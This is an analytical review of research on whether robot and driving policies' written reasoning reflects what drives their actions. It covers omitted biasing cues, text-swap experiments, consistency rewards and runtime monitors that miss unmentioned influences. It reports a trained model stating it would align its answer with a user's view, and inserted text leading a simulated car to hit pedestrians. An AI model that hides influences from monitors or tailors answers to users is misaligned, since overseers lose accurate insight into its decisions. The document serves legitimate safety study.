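A robot arm with no memory can't base its actions on an earlier episode, but developers have begun to add memory. *MemoryVLA* (2025) describes a policy that stores past frames and uses them when the current image is ambiguous. In one simulated task, a cube is visible before cups cover it, and the policy later attends mostly to those early frames when choosing a cup.

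*MemBodied* (2026) shows that memory can determine which of two identical-looking objects a policy chooses. Two mats hold identical blocks, and only the layout at the start of the run indicates which block the robot should put back. The policy with memory chose correctly in all 50 runs. A version without memory moved a block in 40 of its runs and took the left one in 37 of them. If a tester planted an earlier episode in which the robot took the left block, the version without memory would appear to follow it almost every time, because it already favors that block.

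Two further studies changed what the agent remembered. *MomentMem* (2026) edited the colours and positions in the events that a robot had to recall. When the policy made a new plan after the cues had disappeared, it placed the object correctly in both the original and the edited scene in seven of ten pairs. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) studied an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation and retrieves short cards of advice from earlier attempts. In three published steps, a card contained a suggested next action, such as cleaning an apple in the sink, and the agent took exactly that action.

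These results show that remembered content can influence an action, which makes a planted episode a realistic cue. But the memory in each case holds information or advice meant to help with the task, so the results don't test bias. The household example also has no sham control, so the agent might have cleaned the apple anyway.

### A test with a misleading earlier episode

A biasing version would give the robot an accurate but irrelevant memory. This resembles the test in which examples whose right answer was always (A) made language models more likely to answer (A). The experimenter would put a red cup and a blue cup on the table and tell the robot to pick up a cup. The robot's memory would contain one earlier run in which it took the red cup from the left. In the sham condition, the memory would instead contain a run of equal length in which it took a green cup from the middle.

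The robot could follow that memory in two ways, by returning to the left or by taking the red cup again. To separate them, the experimenter runs half of the trials with the red cup still on the left and half with the cups swapped. Let S be the excess rate of going left, compared with the sham, when the red cup is still there, and W the same excess when the blue cup is on the left. If the pull of the old side and the pull of the old object simply add up, then

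pull of the old side = (S + W) / 2

pull of the old object = (S − W) / 2

If S is 40 percentage points and W is 10, the old side accounts for 25 points and the old object for 15. Without the swapped trials, the experimenter could measure the 40 points but couldn't tell whether the policy was repeating the earlier movement or choosing the same object again. Repeating all the trials with an earlier run on the right would reveal whether the policy tends to go left regardless of the earlier run.

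The experimenter also has to check that the robot can use its memory of the earlier episode. After the main trials, the experimenter can tell it to take the same cup as last time and count how often it does. A policy that fails may have no usable record of the episode, and its failure to mention it would then be little evidence that its stated reasoning omits an influence.

The text mentions the cue if it reads "the red cup, as before", but not if it reads only "the red cup", since the cup's colour is visible on the table. A policy that goes left and writes "the left cup is nearer" also omits the earlier episode. Systems like TacitVLA keep a running record of their own sentences on memory tasks, so the experimenter can run a simpler variant by inserting one line about the earlier choice into that record. The policy could quote that line, as the sorting planners quoted printed notes, so its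 text may acknowledge the line more often than the same event stored as images. Running both versions would measure the difference.

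## What does an unmentioned cue prove?

Suppose the cup test has gone as well as it can. Over hundreds of runs, the sticker draws the arm to the left cup far more often than the sham does, and the policy keeps writing "the left cup is nearer" without referring to the sticker. Someone who read only the text would not have learned what was moving the arm. That much is established, but the result doesn't show how the omission came about. At least four explanations fit it:

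| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The policy didn't perceive the cue as such | It can't pick out the sticker when told to, and a plain bright patch moves the arm just as much |
| The cue moved the arm by a path that bypasses the text | The sticker still moves the arm when the experimenter holds the text fixed |
| The cue shaped the text without being named in it | Text written with the sticker on the cup moves the arm even when the sticker is elsewhere |
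| Training gave the text a format with no place for the cue | A policy trained on the same movements with different written reasons does mention it |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run. Bypassing and shaping describe how the sticker affects the arm's movements, while poor perception and a narrow format explain why the text doesn't mention it. For example, a policy might be unable to describe the sticker, and the sticker might also affect its actions without going through the text.

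### Detecting a cue without recognising it

A cue that changes the arm's movement has reached the policy in some form, but perhaps only as a bright patch that makes one cup stand out. In that case, the policy couldn't mention the sticker because it didn't recognize it as one. Perception probes can help check for this, and so can the bright patch listed in the table, because a policy that responds the same way to the patch and the sticker is responding to brightness.

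There is some evidence that language models can internally represent a hint they don't mention, in a form they could have named. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, a method that converts a model's intermediate results into the words they most resemble. In reasoning that never mentioned a hint about a Stanford professor, they looked for places where a word such as "professor" was among the top five candidates. They found such words near "answer", after words like "however", and at the start of numbered steps. Because they selected the places where these words appeared, the result doesn't show how much of the reasoning that omits the hint contains them. It does suggest that failure to register the hint is a poor general explanation for omitting it, at least for hints given in words.

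### Measuring the two routes

An experimenter can separate the direct route from the route through the text by swapping texts between runs. Let L(scene, text) be the share of runs in which the arm goes left when the experimenter inserts a given text before the action. Then

direct effect = L(cue scene, sham text) − L(sham scene, sham text)

indirect effect = L(sham scene, cue text) − L(sham scene, sham text)

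where "cue text" is what the policy wrote when the sticker was on the left cup. To learn about silence, the experimenter uses only cue texts that don't mention the sticker.

In an invented example, the arm goes left in 10% of ordinary sham runs and 40% of ordinary cue runs. It goes left in 16% of runs with the sticker on the cup but the sham text inserted, and in 34% with the sticker on the table but the cue text inserted. Compared with ordinary sham runs, the direct effect is 6 percentage points and the indirect effect is 24, so most of the sticker's effect came through text that never mentioned it. The two effects add up to the full 30 points here, but they don't have to, because the sticker might have a larger effect when the text already favours the left cup.

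Inserting text can disturb a policy regardless of what the text means, so the method also needs a control run in which the experimenter reinserts the policy's own words. The action should stay the same in that run.

### ORION's words and ORION's driving

*VLADriveBench* gives the clearest example of text that agrees with the action without guiding it. It tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator, to check whether the speed change named in the text matched the one the model planned. ORION's text and plan agreed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because the text still called for slowing down after the car had already slowed to a crawl. By this measure alone, ORION's explanations look more trustworthy.

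The researchers then replaced ORION's text and left everything else alone. The table shows how the new text changed the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds on an empty city street:

| Text inserted | Average change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text, reinserted | 0.00 m |
| Text from a moment when ORION braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
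| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |

The advice in the text from the braking moment was to maintain speed and follow the lane, not to brake. When the simulated car drove with the pedestrian text inserted throughout, it averaged 8.2 metres per second, compared with 6.5 with its own text. So ORION's text affects its driving, but hardly through what the words mean. The high agreement between the text and the plan is probably because both are based on the same images.

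This means we learn almost nothing when ORION's text omits a cue. A cue might also affect the plan through the text in a way no reader could detect. Three repetitions of "depicts" in each part of the text lengthened the planned distance by 0.23 metres, and 150 shortened it by 3.7 metres. If length matters in ordinary text too, a shop sign that made ORION's description of the street longer might slow the car. This is conjecture, because the researchers planted text in the model rather than cues in the scene.

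### Policies that respond to meaning

Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, planned to cover 0.35 metres less over the next two seconds when given an inserted sentence about stopping for a pedestrian who wasn't there. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road added 0.08 metres. The differences built up when the car drove. After 5.9 seconds, a sentence about a stationary car in the lane had left it 20.1 metres behind its usual position.

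The researchers also placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted the sentence about the clear road. Alpamayo 1.5 then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. With its own text, it stopped every time. The text can evidently outweigh the image when the object is small. Alpamayo was trained on real driving footage, so the simulator's unfamiliar images probably influenced it less than real ones would. *VLADriveBench* therefore treats these effect sizes as upper limits.

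On recordings of real driving, the text mattered less. For each kind of edit that Manalu and colleagues made to a model's reasoning, the table gives the movement of the path beyond that caused by a paraphrase, as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras:

| Policy and recordings | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene | Text replaced by filler | Text deleted |
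|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 19.0% |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 7.4% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning, which is consistent with the result from shuffling words. Alpamayo 1.5 did react to changes in meaning.

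Alpamayo 1.5's largest response, 19.5%, doesn't measure the text's share of the decision, because blanking the cameras removes every object at once, whereas an edited sentence changes one manoeuvre. The last column is more useful for interpreting an unmentioned cue. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence moved its path no further than paraphrasing it did, so the sentence it writes for itself seems to add little to what the images and the car's motion already determine, though a contradictory sentence can still push the path off course. In ordinary use, then, a misleading object in the image can affect the steering independently of the sentence, which may be why replacing the reasons changed nothing in the CausalDriveBench scene.

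For robot arms, the best evidence comes from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, which tested DeepThinkVLA on the ten Goal tasks in LIBERO. The researchers swapped object names in the instruction, in the policy's reasoning text, or in both, so that "stove" might become "cream cheese box":

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
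| Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

With the same wrong instruction, a correct reasoning text raised success by 47.8 points, and success rose in all ten tasks. Before the run, the researchers predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short, so the instruction may also affect the arm directly. The conflict between the instruction and the reasoning text could also explain some of the shortfall.

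Swapping names in the reasoning text lowered performance by about 20 points on Goal but only 3 to 6 points on the other three suites, where the scene makes much of the task clear. The text seems to matter most when the image doesn't make the goal clear. An image of two identical cups doesn't show which one to take either, so in a policy like DeepThinkVLA, much of the sticker's influence on the action could pass through a line such as "take the left cup". In Alpamayo 1.5, I expect more of that influence to bypass the text.

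### Reasons written by someone who knows the outcome

The people or models that write the reasons in a policy's training data usually know what the robot or driver did. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, measured what that knowledge does to the reasons. They gave a large vision-language model 100 driving scenes and asked it, twice per scene, to reason about what the car should do next. The two prompts were identical except that one included ten points from the path the car really took. Two people then scored all 200 texts without being told which prompt had produced them:

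| | Path hidden | Path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with a severe hallucination | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Preferred when the two texts were compared | 60.5% | 24.0% |

The remaining 15.5% of comparisons were ties. A hallucination counted as severe if the invented object, event or traffic control mattered to the decision. In one example, the model was shown the path and invented a mandatory-turn sign to explain the path.

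Huang and colleagues chose scenes with hard braking, stops and sharp turns, so neither rate applies to ordinary driving. Labellers also still invented many causes when the path was hidden. But the comparison is clean, and the likely mechanism is directly relevant to biasing cues. A driver may brake for something outside the camera's view. A labeller who sees the braking and has to explain it will look for a plausible cause in the picture, and may invent one if there is none.

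If the demonstrators favoured cups with stickers, labels written this way could teach a policy to follow stickers and cite distance, without the policy ever representing the sticker as its reason and then leaving it out. (The study covers reasons written by a model. Human annotators who mark the causes before watching the outcome, as some of NVIDIA's do, avoid this particular problem.)

Training two policies on the same movements with different written reasons would test the format explanation properly, but it takes a lot of resources. An easier check is to instruct the robot to take the cup with the sticker and see whether the word "sticker" appears in the parts of the text that don't restate the instruction. If it does, the policy can produce the word and the format has room for it, so the format can't fully explain why the policy didn't mention the sticker in the original test.

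### The argument that silent reasoning can be faithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue, against the usual reading of the hint test, that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They reason that a model's computation runs along many paths at once and a short text can describe only some of it, but what the text does include may still reflect how the model reached its answer. In their view, the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful to know but is different from faithfulness. They support this with four tests on language models, all applied to cases where a hint had changed the answer.

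The first test took each reasoning text that didn't mention the hint and replaced all of it with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had affected it. The answer changed for more than 20% of these texts in many settings, and for 60% in one small model with the black-square hint. In two larger models, the rate reached 72% with the black-square hint but was close to zero with the metadata hint in nearly every case.

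A second test altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning, then had it answer without reasoning. A changed answer suggests that the step reflected something the model relied on. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable reasoning texts that didn't mention the hint contained such a step, for every hint and question set. Gemma-3-4B did worse on this test and better on the three-dots test, so the two tests measure different things.

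The third test sampled 128 responses to each question. If n of them followed the hint and c of those mentioned it, the chance that k randomly chosen responses include at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, this came close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With black squares or metadata, it barely rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is a matter of limited space.

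This is the weakest of the four. If every response had the same 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 responses would do so about 90% of the time, but a single response would still leave the professor out 87% of the time. The flat curves don't rule this out, because a chance close to zero stays close to zero over 16 tries. The judge's errors add to the doubt. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. False reports also accumulate over repeated samples. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of texts with no mention would flag at least one in 16 of them 56% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on texts that contained no word of the hint, and those findings held.

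Their fourth test is the strongest, and it uses the same direct and indirect effects as the cup example above. They took silent reasoning written in response to a hinted question and attached it to the question without the hint. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more probable for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint had influenced the answer through the text. The indirect effect was generally larger for black squares, and the direct effect was generally larger for metadata. In one larger model, Qwen3-32B, silent texts written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less probable, so the hint's push toward that answer must have been direct.

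### The reply, and what each side has shown

Zaman and Srivastava's title responds to an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In the later version, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount of it "remains a dangerous risk". They don't reply further directly, but their definition of faithfulness gives a fuller answer. They consider an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision, even if it doesn't describe every computation. A sticker that determines which cup the arm takes is clearly an important factor, so text that omits it is unfaithful by this definition, however much the text contributed to the choice.

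Much of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of a word. On the practical question of what a reader may conclude, Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument. The sentence "The left cup is nearer" could pass all of Zaman and Srivastava's tests. Replacing it with dots might change the arm's choice, and inserting it in a sham run might send the arm left. A reader would still wrongly believe that distance had determined the choice, and an engineer trying to fix the robot would adjust the wrong thing.

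Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that this reasoning reflects the model's real computation. Among papers on autonomous robots, which they also checked by hand, 14 of 37 did so.

But Zaman and Srivastava are right that an unmentioned cue doesn't show that the policy had in effect already chosen its action and that the text played no part. Their results with swapped texts refute that as a general claim about language models, and the DeepThinkVLA results make it doubtful for at least one robot policy. The omission isn't evidence of concealment either, since none of the four explanations requires the policy to be able to report the cue, not even the one in which the cue shapes the text.

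Barez and colleagues also go too far when they class explanations that rationalise a biased choice as "actively misleading" and keep the milder "lossy, not false" for shortcuts that the text leaves out. A run in the cup test whose text doesn't mention the sticker could belong in either class. To find out which, the experimenter has to test the reason the text gives, here distance. Suppose the left cup keeps its sticker but stands five centimetres farther away than the right one. If the arm switches to the right cup, distance did influence the choice and the original text was incomplete. If the arm still goes left and the policy now writes that the left cup is easier to grasp, distance was probably never the reason.

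### A mention doesn't prove influence

Conversely, mentioning a cue doesn't prove that it influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model may mention a hint only at the end, when it compares its finished answer with the hint. Barez and colleagues add that a high rate of hint mentions doesn't guarantee that the rest of the stated reasoning contributed to the answer, or that the text names every other important factor.

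Driving policies differ in how often they mention things that don't matter. *VLADriveBench* includes a car stopped in the next lane, which the driver can ignore. When the car was 10 to 20 metres away, ORION's text mentioned it essentially every time, compared with 72% of the time for Alpamayo 1.5 and 57% for Alpamayo-R1. If that car were a planted cue, ORION would have the highest acknowledgement rate of the three because it habitually lists vehicles. Mentions can also be wrong. Within 10 metres of a red light, ORION's text referred to the light 85.5% of the time, but gave the right colour in only 54% of those cases.

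Even a full admission may be unconnected to the action. The inserted text described ORION as slowing down and stopping because of a pedestrian in the lane. A coder would readily accept that as an admission, but ORION planned to drive farther.

Editing the text doesn't by itself show whether an admission is true, though. If the sticker directly affects the arm's choice and also causes the policy to write "I chose the cup with the sticker", deleting that sentence will leave the choice unchanged, even though the sentence is true. To check an admission, the experimenter has to move the sticker to the table, keep the seed and everything else the same, and compare how often the choice changes in runs where the policy cited the sticker and in runs where it didn't. If the two rates are the same, the admissions don't help identify which choices the sticker affected.

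## Can training, prompting or monitoring expose an omitted cue?

Moving the sticker and rerunning the robot only helps someone who already suspects the sticker and can repeat the run. A person watching the robot sees only one run and one explanation. Developers have tried to make these explanations more reliable by rewarding better ones in training, asking for them in the prompt, and checking them against the action as the robot runs. Most of these methods test whether the explanation agrees with the scene or the action. "The left cup is nearer" agrees with both, so it would pass these tests even though it omits the sticker.

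### Rewarding text that fits together

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a driving policy for planning a path close to the human driver's, regardless of the text it writes. Foutter and colleagues used 200 recorded scenes to compare Alpamayo models from before and after such training, and a person judged the text. The path often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse.

They therefore trained a critic, Pinocchio, to score the text as well. Pinocchio is a small vision-language model that checks five links in a planner's output:

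- The scene description matches the camera image.
- The reason follows from the scene description.
- The named manoeuvre fits the reason.
- The path carries out the named manoeuvre.
- The path does what the reason says.

Its training set contained 40,000 outputs, some deliberately corrupted, for example by swapping in the reason from another scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent. For the second link, it compared the reason with the image instead of the description. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four people on 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the link.

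Pinocchio gives each link a probability P of being consistent, and the planner's reward is

reward = −(path error) + Σ log P(link is consistent) + a term for correct formatting

The logarithm heavily penalises a single broken link. If all five links have a probability of 0.95, their log probabilities sum to about −0.3. If one link's probability drops to 0.01, the sum falls to −4.8, which penalises the planner as much as 4.5 metres of extra path error.

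Foutter and colleagues trained the same planner with several rewards and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. An output counts as consistent only if Gemini accepts all five links:

| Reward | Consistent outputs | Path error (ADE) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Path error only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Text makes the planner surer of its own path | 25.0% | 5.55 m |
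| Path is likelier with its own text than with text for another manoeuvre | 43.9% | 4.20 m |
| A judge compares the output with a reference | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Pinocchio, with path error | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent outputs but modestly increased path error. Foutter and colleagues report an increase of about 5%, but their figures give 3.7%. The gain over the judge came from the two links that end in the path, though the judge's planner described the scene more accurately.

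As in the hazard test, part of the lead may come from Gemini being both labeller and scorer. The comparison also provides little evidence about the reward based on text for another manoeuvre, which comes closest to rewarding text that affects the path. Such a reward could increase the text's effect on the path without making the text more consistent. Foutter and colleagues don't report rewriting a trained planner's text to see whether the path changed with it.

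They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An omitted cue poses a more basic problem, because reasoning can be consistent without mentioning it. Suppose the cup robot writes that two cups stand on the table, that the left one is nearer, and that it will take the left one, and then does so. All five links hold even though the robot never mentions the sticker.

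Gemini is instructed to penalize false or contradictory claims but to accept brief or vague reasons. Leaving out the sticker therefore carries no penalty, while mentioning it adds a claim that could be wrong. The judge's reward could discourage mentioning the sticker even more. Gemini wrote the judge's reference reasons with the driven path in view, and mentioning the sticker when the reference does not would probably lower the score.

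Training for consistency between text and movement could remove a useful warning. If the sticker pulls the arm left while the text reads "take the right cup", a reader can see that something is wrong. Training can remove that mismatch by changing either the movement or the text, and a new text that justifies taking the left cup would hide the sticker's influence better than the old one did.

### Rewarding text that predicts behaviour

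Counterfactual simulation training, which Hase and Potts developed for language models, penalises omissions. It turns their scoring method into a reward, given when a second model, the simulator, uses the reasoning to predict correctly what the first model would answer without the cue.

If the cue changed the answer, the simulator will usually need the model to admit this in order to predict correctly. A false admission would mislead the simulator when the cue had no effect. The reward depends only on whether the model's reasoning lets someone else tell if it follows cues, not on whether it follows them.

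When the reasoning misleads the simulator, an untrained copy of the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it states the cue's influence. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original text less likely. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning noted her opinion, called the act minor and answered no, without saying that her opinion had determined the answer. After training, the model argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

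On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator flagged 12% of the cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other answers. A simulator given only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from access to the stated reasoning.

For other comparisons, Hase and Potts combine the two error rates into one score:

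G-mean = √(share of cue-driven answers recognised × share of other answers correctly left alone)

The score is zero for a simulator that flags every answer or none. With GPT-OSS-120B and MMLU questions, the score reached 81% on six cues that had not appeared in training, while reinforcement learning without the rewriting step levelled off at about 67%. A smaller model trained on MMLU questions also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions, so the tendency to admit cues carried over to new subjects.

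The training helped much less with cues against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, even though its training included those same cues. Training may therefore do less to expose a sticker that steers the arm away from a cup than one that draws the arm towards it.

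Another reason for caution about the two cups is that the cues in training pointed to the wrong option 80% of the time. A model could often work out the right answer, detect that it was about to give a different one, and name the cue as the reason. The doughnut text follows this pattern. When both cups are acceptable, the policy has no such conflict to detect.

### What would have to change for a robot

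The simulator predicts one of two letters, whereas the same robot policy may take either cup in the same scene. It would have to predict a rate instead. Let q be the share of sham runs in which it expects the arm to go left, and s the measured share. A suitable reward for the text is

−(q − s)²

Suppose the arm goes left in 10% of sham runs. If the text from a cued run reads "the left cup is nearer", the simulator might predict 90%, for a reward of −0.64. If the text reads "the right cup is easier to reach, but I am taking the one with the sticker", it might predict 15%, for a reward of almost zero. The simulator may also guess the rate from the picture alone, so the test needs a second simulator without the text for comparison, as in Hase and Potts's experiments.

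Measuring s takes many runs per scene, although sampling first movements from a saved simulator state would require much less computation. Robot training data lacks reasoning text that admits the influence of placement cues, and someone who has compared the runs could write those admissions into the text.

Using rewriting to teach a policy to mention the sticker could also strengthen the sticker's effect on its actions, because a reasoning VLA's actions may depend on the text it writes. Hase and Potts found a related problem when weighting the most helpful examples too heavily, which could make models follow cues more often. They added examples without cues to keep the answers stable. With a robot, the experimenter would add sham runs and measure the excess choice rate before and after training.

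The hardest part is that a robot's scene contains many possible cues. In one experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the question whose answer the simulator had to predict. The model hadn't seen the cue, so it had to guess which one to discuss and describe how it would react. When it guessed wrong, its reasoning didn't help the simulator. Training on freely varied questions, where almost anything might change, raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points. A robot policy trained on stickers might well learn to mention stickers but not the position of the cups.

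### Asking for the evidence

Prompting is far cheaper. Rahimiakbar and colleagues wrote an "evidence-first" prompt that told the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. They compared it with an ordinary request for reasoning on the same scenes, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Scenes with misleading cues | Ordinary prompt | Evidence-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons (40): errors towards the cue | 39 | 39 |
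| Polygons: errors with no cue mentioned | 6 | 0 |
| COCO photographs (65): errors towards the cue | 54 | 62 |
| COCO photographs: errors with no cue mentioned | 46 or 47 | 60 |

On the polygons, the prompt exposed every omitted cue but prevented no errors. That would still be a success if the only goal were to learn what influenced the model. But on the photographs, the same model given the same prompt made more errors and omitted the cue more often. Across 12 combinations of model and task, silent failures fell in four, stayed the same in three and rose in five.

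Changing the cue itself had a more striking effect in one test. Adding a note that the written suggestion came from an earlier annotator and might be wrong reduced silent failures on 49 polygon scenes from 39 to 5. The model still followed the suggestion on 43 scenes, as before. The new wording gave the model a source to cite in its explanation, which a sticker doesn't.

Hase and Potts also tried prompts. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how they would test its reasoning raised its score by about 11 points, compared with 36 points from training. GPT-OSS-120B largely did not follow instructions about how to reason, and giving it more room to reason didn't help consistently. Robot policies could be even harder to prompt because they are trained to use one fixed format. Any such prompt also needs a sham run, since a policy told to report cues may report a sticker that had no effect.

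### Checking the plan against the action

Other methods leave the policy alone and check each output before the robot acts on it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, do this for a robot arm whose policy writes a list of subtasks and names the next one. Their method has three steps:

1. The policy generates up to ten possible movement sequences for the subtask.
2. A simulator predicts where each sequence would leave the objects.
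3. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the first image of the episode and the written subtask. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The check targets a real weakness, because in one test on familiar tasks the written plans were always correct and the failures came from the movements. For example, the robot grasped the cream cheese when the plan named the soup. With changed backgrounds and camera angles, the method succeeded in 45% of runs, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. Those figures depend on a simulator that can predict the outcome almost perfectly. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which would make more mistakes.

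Wu and colleagues call the match between plan and outcome "embodied CoT (chain-of-thought) faithfulness", a narrower property than faithfulness as used here. Their check tests whether the arm did what the text described, but not why the text named that cup. If the sticker pulls the arm left while the text reads "pick up the right cup", the check rejects the leftward movements and removes the sticker's influence. But if the sticker led the policy to write "pick up the left cup", the check makes sure that the arm follows that text. In the invented example where 24 of the sticker's 30 points came through the text, a perfect check would remove roughly the other 6. It might also increase the 24, because the arm would follow every text that named the left cup.

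Yu and colleagues propose using their AI judges as runtime monitors for driving, to check whether Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons match its paths. On the 100 pairs of reasons and paths with human labels, the best monitor, Claude Opus 5.5 given lane position, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. A monitor that used fixed rules to match phrases to movements caught 9 and raised 13 false alarms.

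Judging plans quickly enough is difficult because the car makes a new one every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one plan. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms. With another judge, Qwen3.5-4B, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

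Mismatches are worth catching for safety, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. But even a perfect consistency check would have passed those two, because they matched their text. It would also have passed 5 of the 15 unsafe paths that Yu and colleagues picked from hazardous scenes.

An omitted cue can pass in the same way. The car that slows down for both a pedestrian and the advert on a parked van cites only the pedestrian. A person screening the text would accept that reason because the pedestrian is really there, slowing down is safe, and the explanation makes sense. The monitor would accept the path because it slows down. The faster path that the policy would have planned without the advert would reveal the advert's influence, but neither the person nor the monitor sees that path.

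A monitor could produce the path planned without the van by painting the van out of the image and planning again. It would need several samples of each path and a sham edit for comparison, all before the car had to act. It would also have to pick out the van from everything else in view, without help from the reasoning text.
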